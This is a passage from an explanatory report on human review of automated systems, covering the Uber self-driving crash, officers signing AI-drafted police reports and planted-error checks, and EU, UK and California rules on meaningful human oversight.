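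Vasquez had looked away from the road for about a third of the trip. Her last glance down lasted about five seconds, and she looked up roughly one second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that her personal phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

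The report also criticised Uber. Until autumn 2017 the company had put two operators in each car, one to watch the road and the other to monitor the system and record problems. It then removed the second operator, which gave the remaining one more to do and left nobody to notice if that person stopped paying attention. Uber's cameras filmed its operators, but the company rarely reviewed the recordings to check whether operators followed its ban on phones. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision, inadequate risk assessment and lack of measures against automation complacency (overconfidence in a system that usually works) as contributing factors.

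### Who faced prosecution

In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Arizona law defines this as causing a death by failing to perceive a substantial risk, where the failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done.

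The charge never went to trial because Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to endangerment, a lesser offence that does not require proof of causing a death. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash, but it faced no criminal penalty.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator had little control over the system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A light in the control room had gone off when the system signaled a valve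 to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed when it was stuck open.

Htin's "liability sponge" is a similar idea, but Elish is concerned with public blame as well as legal liability. She argues that it is unfair to blame people for failing at a task that nobody could do reliably. She also argues that investigators and the public notice the person nearest to the accident and overlook the managers and engineers who made earlier decisions.

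The argument from ability only partly applies to Vasquez. It is difficult for a tired operator who is watching the road to avoid reacting too slowly. But looking at a phone for five seconds is a choice, and watching the road was the main purpose of the job. Uber had prohibited phone use, and Herzberg could not protect herself from an inattentive operator. If the law excused operators whenever automation made their work boring, they would have less reason to resist distraction.

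Vasquez's defence disputed some of this. She said she was only listening to a television programme on her personal phone and had been looking at work messages on another device. If a jury had believed her, Uber's own demands on her attention would have become part of the explanation, but because of her plea the case never went to trial.

The argument about attention is stronger. The NTSB called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have foreseen it, and the company had more ways to prevent it than Vasquez did. It could have kept the second operator, shortened shifts or watched a sample of its videos. Prosecuting Vasquez was defensible, but no one faced criminal consequences for the decisions that made her lapse so dangerous. Holding the company liable would not have required letting her off, since both can be at fault for the same death.

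The cap on slide screening, by contrast, lets regulators act before a patient is harmed. A laboratory that lets someone examine 130 slides in full in a day has broken the rule even if every result is correct. Arizona had no comparable limit on how long a test operator could watch the road alone, and it did not require Uber to check that its operators were watching. The NTSB criticised the state's weak oversight of testing.

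### What employers owe reviewers

Few reviewers have a statutory cap like the one for slide screening, so their protection comes mainly from general employment law. US federal law does not require rest breaks for most adult workers. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to remove recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm, so it does little for reviewers whose main problem is boredom.

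British law is more specific. The Working Time Regulations 1998 entitle workers to a 20-minute break if they work more than six hours. Employers must also provide adequate breaks where the pattern of work puts workers' health or safety at risk, in particular because the work is monotonous or they cannot control its pace. Separate regulations from 1992 require employers to plan screen work to include breaks or changes of activity. These rules protect workers' health but do not guarantee that workers stay alert enough to catch errors.

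Professional guidance is often closer to what accurate review requires. *Laboratory Organisation* (2003), from England's national cervical screening programme (NHSCSP), recommends that smear screeners take 20-minute breaks, ideally away from the screening room. The American recommendations that Elsheikh describes include two paid 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch in an eight-hour day, and screeners should not spend them entering data or checking other samples. Courts could treat such guidance as evidence of reasonable practice, as they do with clinical guidelines.

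Rotation can help, as long as people move to a different kind of work. How employers divide the task also matters. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) asked experts in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answer the system marked badly. This might suit an employer who knows where the system fails. But reviewers who look only there will miss new kinds of failure, so they also need some random cases.

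Employers can owe a further duty to reviewers who read or watch disturbing material. *Kozarov v Victoria* (2022) concerned a solicitor who developed post-traumatic stress disorder after working on child sexual abuse cases for a state prosecution office. The office had a written policy on the risk of trauma but had not put it into practice. The High Court of Australia held that the nature of the work made the risk obvious, so the employer should have checked on her welfare and offered to move her to other work without waiting for signs of illness. The court restored her award of A$435,000. English courts have generally required more of claimants. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can usually assume that its employees can cope with the normal pressures of the job unless it knows of a particular problem.

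Content moderators, who review violent and sexual posts for social media companies, have relied on similar arguments. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. It also agreed to have the contractors who employed them provide counselling, and to let moderators mute videos and view them in black and white. The settlement does not bind other companies, but employers whose reviewers read similar material will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that nobody knew how to reduce it.

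## Police officers who sign reports drafted by AI

Unlike most reviewers, a police officer who checks an AI-drafted report usually witnessed the events it describes, which should make mistakes easier to spot. But the draft is also easy to trust, because it comes from a recording of those events and reads like the officer's own account.

Draft One is the most popular AI tool for drafting police reports in the United States. Axon, the leading supplier of police body cameras, released it in April 2024. Axon says that 600 US departments use it and that it has contributed to 600,000 reports, according to a July 2026 DonanımHaber article, *Yapay zeka ABD polisine bela oldu*.

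### From a recording to a signed report

When an officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and Axon's software transcribes it. About five minutes later the officer can request a draft, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026). The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether police made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The officer can also dictate or type extra details. A language model then writes the narrative, by default in the first person.

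The model works from a transcript of the audio and does not analyse the video, so it cannot describe a knife that nobody mentioned aloud. Where information is missing, it leaves a bracketed placeholder for the officer to fill in. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group, points out that the transcription software may mishear or invent words and that the language model may add further mistakes. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that a body camera at a Utah traffic stop picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and that the resulting report stated that an officer had turned into a frog.

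Before submitting the report, the officer types his or her name under a statement. In Axon's standard wording, the officer confirms that he or she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it matches his or her recollection, and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can change this wording.

Some officers may be unable to check the draft against the recording. When an administrator creates a new category of user, Axon's default setting lets those users read transcripts and generate drafts but not play the footage. Unless the department changes the setting, officers in that category can check the draft only against their memory and an AI-generated transcript.

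Prosecutors rely on police reports to decide what to charge, and judges rely on them to decide whether there is probable cause to hold a suspect. Most US convictions result from guilty pleas, so usually nobody questions the officer at a trial. In July 2024 a police captain in Lafayette, Indiana, told Axon he could "almost guarantee" that Draft One reports had played a part in plea deals. When the magazine Mother Jones asked which cases, the department could not find a list. A defendant might therefore accept a plea offer because of a mistake in a report, with neither lawyer knowing that the mistake came from software.

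If a case does go to trial, the officer has to defend the report. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* reports a 2026 talk to police executives by Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association. He warned that a defence lawyer may ask what the software added and why the report differs from the recording. An officer who signed without reading carefully can lose credibility in other cases too. Atstupenas also expects officers to check their first few drafts closely, then relax after dozens of accurate ones. Experiments with radiologists have measured this automation bias.

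### Two checks that departments can switch off

Axon offers departments two optional checks on whether officers read the drafts. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must remove before submitting the report or copying the whole draft. Axon's examples include a spy network of highly trained squirrels. In Warren, Michigan, a demonstration draft cleared the main suspect because of an alibi involving a time loop, according to WXYZ's *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*.

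The other check requires the officer to change 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the words. At 10 per cent, that is 40 words of a 400-word draft. A department can block reports that fall short or only show the officer a warning. Removing the absurd sentences does not count, but moving words, deleting them and filling in placeholders all do. An officer can therefore pass without correcting any errors, and may have to change an accurate draft to pass.

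In 2025 Mother Jones used public records requests to find out how departments had configured the software. Six of the seven departments that responded had turned off the features that required officers to review drafts. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required a minimum amount of editing but let officers bypass this requirement. Nearly all the departments had also declined to restrict the software to certain types of crime. South Jordan's officers had used it for more than 900 reports, on matters ranging from welfare checks to kidnapping.

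Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, had also removed the notice telling readers that a report came from AI. Axon had told Lafayette that it included the notice by default "in the spirit of transparency", but that the department could easily turn it off. Axon says publicly that its settings compel officers to review the text, but this is true only in departments that use those settings. Police in Fresno, California, replied that their evaluation was going well and that they planned to use Draft One for more types of incident, in coordination with the district attorney.

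These replies do not explain why a department would turn off the checks. Saving time is a likely reason, since departments buy the software mainly to reduce paperwork. A University of South Carolina study found that the software saved officers no time on reports because they had to verify and correct the drafts. A department that insists on careful review may therefore not get the time savings it paid for.

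Some departments have since adopted the checks. Warren began a 60-day trial in August 2026 with planted errors and a 10 per cent editing requirement. Phoenix started a 90-day trial in October with an intentional error in every draft, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). Prosecutors in Macomb County, Michigan, now ask police to test officers with obvious errors. King County, Washington, has gone further by refusing AI-assisted reports, as has Connecticut's chief prosecutor, who has suspended their use in criminal cases statewide.

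### What a defence lawyer can prove in Utah and California

The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on 7 May 2025, requires a report written partly or wholly by generative AI to include a disclaimer and a certification that its author has read and reviewed it for accuracy. Police departments must also have a policy on AI, and officers who violate that policy may face discipline.

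California's SB 524 took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 524* requires each police department to have a policy that AI-assisted reports must name the program and include the officer's signature, verifying that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The department must also keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it used. According to the California Legislature's *SB 524* (2025), the California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and amendments narrowed the audit trail requirement before the bill passed.

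| What the defence wants to prove | Records required in Utah | Records required in California |
|---|---|---|
| AI helped to write the report | Disclaimer | Disclosure naming the program |
| The officer vouched for it | Certification of having reviewed it for accuracy | Signature verifying that the facts are true |
| The officer missed an AI error | None | First draft, to compare with the signed report and the recording |
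| The officer added a false statement | None | First draft, to compare with the signed report |
| The officer reviewed it too quickly | None | None |

If an officer reads a report carefully but misses an error, the Utah certification is still true, because it states that the officer reviewed the report. In California the officer has verified a false fact, which gives the defence more to use in cross-examination.

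The first draft is the most useful of these records, but Axon originally chose not to keep it. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, an Axon product manager said the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. EFF pointed out that the software as it then stood could not comply with SB 524. Axon scheduled a feature for December 2025 that keeps the original draft, but it is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on to comply.

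Axon does not store the details that officers dictate or type before the software writes the draft, although the audit trail records that an officer dictated something. If the draft contains a threat that nobody can hear on the recording, the defence cannot tell, even from the first draft and the audit trail, whether the officer supplied it or the AI invented it.

A similar gap affected an Arizona case. A state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera for drink-driving and disclosed in a statement that another product, Truleo AI, had helped to write it and that all the facts came from the trooper's own account. ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report* reports that Commissioner Daniel Fenzel released Quidera because that account was not attached. Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative the AI had written, so he could not find probable cause. Prosecutors could still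 pursue the charges. California's law might not have helped Fenzel, since it requires police to keep what the AI wrote but not what the officer told it. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office has since written to police agencies about their AI disclosures (Grigg, 2026, *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

### How planted errors measure attention

None of these records shows how often an officer notices mistakes. A tester can measure this by planting a known number of errors in the drafts. If an officer finds 18 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 90 per cent.

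A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty, even when the result is perfect. Suppose that a reviewer has a true catch rate of *c*, that all the errors are equally hard to find, and that finding one does not affect the chance of finding another. The probability of catching all *n* is then *c* multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent lower bound is the value of *c* for which that probability is only 5 per cent:

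cⁿ = 0.05, so c = 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is 86 per cent for 20 errors and 95 per cent for 59. A reviewer with a true catch rate below 86 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding all 20. For a single error the bound is 5 per cent, so an officer who passes the test on one report has provided almost no evidence of careful reading. Any misses lower the bound, which is about 72 per cent for the reviewer who found 18 out of 20.

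Draft One does not currently measure officers' attention. The software blocks a report until every planted error is gone, so every report that passes has a perfect score. An officer who overlooks a planted error, such as the time loop, can try to submit the report, see an error message and go back to look for it. To measure attention, Axon would have to record what the officer missed on the first attempt. The audit entries listed in its guide cover requests for drafts, signatures and changes to settings, but not failed attempts to submit.

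The planted errors are also too easy to catch. Even someone who knows nothing about the incident will notice the squirrels while skimming. But many real errors look plausible. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" to show that he is listening, which the AI might report as agreement or even a confession. To catch that, the officer has to remember the conversation or replay it. An officer could therefore find all 59 absurd sentences and still miss most of the mistakes that could get someone convicted. Officers who know that each draft contains a planted error may also stop reading carefully once they have found it.

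Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, proposes a ratio that would reveal this problem:

ratio = miss rate on the machine's own errors ÷ miss rate on planted errors

If an officer misses 2 per cent of planted errors and 40 per cent of the AI's own (both figures invented), the miss rate is 20 times higher for the AI's errors, and the planted ones are far too easy to spot. The miss rate for the AI's own errors takes more work to measure, because someone has to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings, list the AI's errors and see which ones remain in the signed reports. California departments now have to keep the records needed for this comparison.

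### Comparing changes with known errors

The same sample would give the AI's error rate, which makes a cheaper check possible. Suppose the system makes a mistake in 5 per cent of its outputs and the reviewer changes 0.1 per cent of them:

highest possible catch rate = 0.1% ÷ 5% = 2%

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs contain a mistake and the reviewer changes ten outputs. The reviewer has caught at most 2 per cent of the mistakes, and fewer if some of those ten outputs were already correct. Ghanem similarly argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it.

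This calculation can expose rubber-stamping but cannot prove that a review was good, because a reviewer who changes 5 per cent of outputs may have changed the wrong ones. Police departments would also have to count factual corrections separately from other edits. Where officers must change 10 per cent of the words in each report, the raw override rate would be 100 per cent even if nobody corrected a fact.

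### What airports do differently

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. Many use threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine occasionally inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the machine displays a message and records the miss. Projection also means that screeners see threats more often, so they should miss fewer of them.

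Riz à Porta, Sterchi and colleagues (2018) report that projection increases screeners' attention and motivation, but they stress that the images must look realistic. If an inserted image has a telltale edge or shading, screeners can learn to spot that instead of the bomb. Some projected images do look artificial, so Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger tested security officers with projected images from an international airport in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. Draft One's squirrels have the same weakness, because they are extremely easy to recognize as insertions.

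Planting more realistic errors would create a danger that airports do not face. A projected bomb disappears once the screener responds, but a false sentence about who threw the first punch could stay in a police report and help to convict someone. Absurd errors are safer because a prosecutor who saw one would know to ignore it. A department that wanted a harder test could have the software reveal and delete each planted error as soon as the officer signs, before anyone else sees the report. It could also use copies of reports from closed cases, but officers would then know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual.

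Staff have reasonable objections to such tests. Secret tests can damage trust, and dealing with planted errors leaves officers less time for real ones. Managers may also punish people for bad luck. An officer who catches 90 per cent of errors on average has an 88 per cent chance of missing at least one in a set of 20 planted errors, so a rule that penalised any miss would punish most good reviewers. Researchers who study airport screeners recommend pooling results before judging an individual.

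Police departments have another reason to avoid measuring how often officers catch errors in AI-drafted reports. US prosecutors must disclose evidence that seriously undermines the credibility of their witnesses, and an officer's record of missed errors might qualify. A department could reduce the risk of disclosure by publishing only the combined rate for all its officers, but a defence lawyer would still have good reason to ask for the individual results.

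## Laws that require meaningful human review

Utah and California require police officers to sign for the accuracy of reports that AI helped to write. Broader laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California cover decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. How they apply depends on whether a person played a real part in the decision. These broader laws place duties on organisations, not on the reviewers they employ.

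Recruitment is a useful test case for these laws. Suppose a retailer's AI system recommends rejecting 1,000 job applicants. A recruiter reviews the recommendations, accepts 980 and invites the other 20 applicants to an interview.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that filters job applications. Under Article 14, the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the provider must enable these overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

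| What the overseer must be able to do | Example for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Spot that it has begun to reject everyone from one college |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 40 is a probability or a rank |
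| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reinstate a rejected applicant |
| Intervene in the system or stop it | Halt the screening while someone investigates |

The rule on automation bias is the weakest of these because it concerns awareness of the bias but does not expressly require anyone to reduce it. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police and border authorities.

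The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Article 26(2) requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The retailer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and tell applicants that it is using AI. If the retailer has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the regulator. The Act does not define "support", but the word could reasonably include time. A recruiter who has three hours for 1,000 rejections has less than 11 seconds for each.

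Neither article imposes a duty on the recruiter personally. If the recruiter overlooks an obvious mistake, the regulator can act against the retailer or the provider, and the recruiter answers only to the employer. A self-employed recruiter who chose and used the system would be a deployer and have a deployer's duties.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties between providers and deployers does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot meet its duty just by adding a warning to the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They also think that a deployer's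 duty to provide training and support should include measures against automation bias. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

Providers can avoid these duties by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this exemption because a person may defer to a system that is only supposed to assist. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants normally does not qualify. Bauer adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by adding a person who cannot overturn the output.

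### When the AI Act's rules apply

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by other EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

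A provider or deployer that breaks its duties will face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. For a retailer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

### EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Even when the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

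In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases when the applicant had a low score.

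Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can be automated under Article 22 even if the person responsible had the power to change it. An employer could therefore comply fully with the AI Act and still break the GDPR. This follows from the judgment, but the court did not consider a reviewer who examines every file independently and who might agree with nearly every score without relying on any of them.

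Fines under Article 22 can be very large. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for using automated systems to suspend drivers suspected of fraud and deactivate those with low ratings. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that it was the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber plans to appeal, and says that it ended these practices in 2021 and 2022 and that people now review suspensions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* makes clear that the fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly, so it does not show how large a fine for lack of human review alone would be.

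Recruiters are likely to face more scrutiny from regulators soon. The board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities has chosen automated recruitment for its joint enforcement work in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### The UK's new test

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

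UK law restricts automated decisions less than EU law does. A UK organisation can generally automate significant decisions as long as it informs people, lets them comment on and contest the result, and provides human intervention if they ask. Stricter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the test on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, a reviewer needs training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy. Designing the system does not count as involvement in its decisions, because the designers finished their work before there was any applicant to consider. The ICO expected to publish a final version in summer 2026, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*,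 but does not appear to have done so by early December. It is also preparing a statutory code that courts will have to take into account, but the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

The ICO also examined recruitment, using evidence from more than 30 employers. It found that often nobody was meaningfully involved in decisions, although many employers said their software only supported human ones. In one common arrangement, a manager looks only at the candidates the software has shortlisted. If the manager lacks the time, information or authority to go beyond that list, the ICO considers that the software has rejected everyone else, according to Tech Times' *ICO Tells UK Employers* (2026). The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably breaking the rules, and they agreed to act on its recommendations.

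These findings cast doubt on what organisations report about themselves. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2 per cent reported no oversight. In another survey, 1 per cent of businesses said they made automated decisions in 2024. The ICO suggests this figure is low because many systems still involve people to some extent, but businesses that mistake an automated decision for an assisted one would also say they made none.

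### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has a more precise definition. Its rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person to count as involved, he or she must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
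- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply by 1 January 2027. They must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, unless an exception applies, let people opt out. These duties don't apply to a business whose reviewers meet all three conditions, so businesses have a strong incentive to claim that their reviewers meet them.

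### Applying the laws to the recruiter

No law sets an acceptance rate above which review stops being meaningful. The result depends on what the recruiter did before accepting the 980 rejections:

| Law | Recruiter reads each application, understands the system and can overrule it | Recruiter approves the rejections in batches without reading the applications |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The retailer probably complies | The retailer is in breach if it failed to provide training, authority or support |
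| GDPR | Probably not an automated decision, though *SCHUFA* leaves room for argument | Automated, and unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK GDPR | Meaningful human involvement | Automated, but normally lawful with safeguards |
| California | Human involvement, so the rules do not apply | The retailer must give notice, explanations and, in many cases, an opt-out |

The acceptance rate is useful evidence only alongside the AI's error rate. If 2 per cent of the rejections were wrong, a perfect reviewer would also have accepted 98 per cent. If 10 per cent were wrong, the recruiter caught at most 20 of 100 mistakes, by the override-rate check used for police reports. The retailer could estimate the error rate by having a second recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the AI's recommendation.

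A regulator would also want to know whether the recruiter opened the applications and for how long. California's definition is the easiest to apply here, because a recruiter who saw only a score and a name cannot have analysed other relevant information. The AI Act is the hardest to apply, because a well-trained recruiter with plenty of time might still approve everything out of laziness, and it is unclear whether the retailer would then have broken Article 26(2). The retailer would have a weaker defence if it had seen the approval times and done nothing.

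### Whether the law demands the impossible

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight. Green concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because officials can point to a human safeguard that does not work.

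Htin similarly argues that the AI Act, which requires a person to be present, does not ensure that the person is capable of oversight. Htin cites a 2016 experiment in which participants followed a robot during a simulated fire even though they had seen it malfunction and a marked exit was available. Another example is the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, whose pilots did not notice for several minutes that the automatic throttle had failed.

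Emergencies are a poor comparison for recruitment because the participants and pilots had to react quickly, whereas a recruiter can reread an application and compare it with the job description. Tests of doctors working with AI are a closer comparison. Doctors with time to think still accepted many wrong answers, but they also caught some, so oversight can be worthwhile even when it is unreliable. The objection is therefore strongest against laws that treat a human reviewer as sufficient protection.

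The wording of the AI Act partly answers this objection. Article 14 requires the provider to make effective oversight possible, but does not require overseers to catch every error. If nobody can effectively oversee a system, the provider has not complied and should not sell it for that use. This is close to Green's own proposal that a government agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, though Green would also require public approval. For recruitment systems, the AI Act lets providers assess their own compliance, so nobody independent has to confirm that the oversight works before the system goes on sale.

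Technical standards could make the duty more demanding. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards now being prepared should refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that companies should ideally test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. They accept that legislators may find this too expensive and offer a checklist of known causes and remedies as an alternative. They also warn that reviewers may overcorrect and become so suspicious that they overrule good advice. The retailer would then hold some unnecessary interviews, but a benefits office that overruled correct decisions could deprive people of money they were owed.

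Htin would change the law of negligence instead. Deployers would have to design the work around human limits and train reviewers with examples of the system failing. If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show it had followed a recognised risk-management standard. Developers and deployers would also have to report failures to a shared database, so that a company could not later call a known problem unforeseeable. These duties would move much of the burden away from the reviewer. But a developer could follow a general standard without measuring whether reviewers catch its system's mistakes, so the presumption might be too easy to rebut.

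### How a regulator could prove automation bias

If the recruiter wrongly accepted the AI's rejection of an excellent candidate, that alone would not establish automation bias, because the recruiter might have rejected the same person without AI. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that psychologists normally need many decisions, and usually an experiment, to detect a bias. Recreating the retailer's working conditions for an experiment would be slow and expensive. There is also no standard test for automation bias. A well-known test for unconscious prejudice has not settled similar questions, because researchers still dispute how well it predicts behaviour.

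Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators and courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the work. An expert could look at what the retailer told its recruiters about automation bias and whether the timing of their decisions suggests they were paying attention.

Proof of bias also requires knowing what the right decision was, which is often disputed in recruitment. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers its system fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women:

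(3 ÷ 10) ÷ (4 ÷ 10) = 75%

The result fails the provider's test, but shortlisting one more woman would have made the rates equal. EU discrimination law has no fixed threshold and depends more on context, so a recruiter who accepted this shortlist may not have made a mistake.

The retailer could avoid part of this problem by planting applications from clearly qualified people among the rejections, since it would know that those people should not have been rejected. Regulators can avoid more of it by relying on data protection law, which requires them to show only that the recruiter took no meaningful part in the decision. The GDPR also requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, so a retailer with no records of its reviews would be in a weak position.

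### A model of enforceable penalties

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a reviewer is capable of overruling a machine, so some companies may want a contractual promise. Suppose the retailer hires an agency to screen applicants with AI. The agency says its recruiters can catch the system's mistakes and promises to pay a large sum if the work fails. An agency without capable recruiters would expect to pay more often, so the promise gives the retailer a reason to believe the agency's claim. Bauer's model concerns how large a contractual penalty courts will enforce. It does not cover regulators' fines.

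The payment must exceed the loss, because the retailer will not always be able to prove that the work failed. Proof is harder still if the people checking the work use the same underlying AI model as the agency, since they will tend to miss the same errors. With a basic chance of proof of 85 per cent and a 40 per cent reduction for shared errors, a loss of £100,000 requires this payment:

£100,000 ÷ (0.85 × 0.6) = about £196,000

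The clause must therefore be worth 1.96 times the loss, and the agency must be able to afford it. Under *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would accept preserving human skill as such an interest, but only if a clause of that kind would persuade companies to preserve it. Courts would then enforce a clause worth up to four times the loss, and would otherwise award only ordinary compensation.

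This makes the argument circular, because a clause persuades companies only if they expect courts to enforce it. If *m* is the multiple that companies currently expect and *F(m)* is the share of contracts for which that multiple is high enough, the next expected multiple in England is:

1 + 3 × F(m)

If companies expect courts to enforce twice the loss, that is enough for 46 per cent of the contracts in Bauer's calibration, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38, then 3.12, and eventually 4. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, that is enough for only about 1 per cent, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and then 1. At 1, the clause is worth no more than ordinary compensation and can no longer be used to tell which agencies have capable recruiters. The turning point between these two outcomes is an expected multiple of 1.77.

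Losing insurance can push the multiple below this point. If agencies can afford to pay only 1.5 times the loss, clients stop believing larger promises, and courts no longer see an interest to protect. In Bauer's simulation, three periods of reduced cover are enough to make the fall permanent, even if the insurers return. Bauer suggests that insurers' decision in January 2026 to exclude generative AI from some policies could have this effect.

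The main weakness is the assumption about judges. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised an interest in preserving human skill. Judges also normally consider the contract in dispute and would rarely have evidence of how similar clauses affect a whole market. The limit of four times the loss comes from one English dispute over interest on a late loan, and other calibrations put the turning point between about 1.6 and 2.2. A computer proof checker verified part of the mathematics, but it cannot test whether the legal assumptions are realistic.

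Companies may also be able to avoid the problem, because the English rule covers only payments triggered by a breach of contract. The agency could instead agree on a price that falls whenever an audit finds too many mistakes. Bauer accepts that the harm from unenforceable penalties cannot exceed the cost of drafting such an alternative. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which the paper discloses. The model is more useful as a warning that contracts may not reveal whether human review works than as a prediction of what English courts will do.

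### Who can claim compensation in Europe

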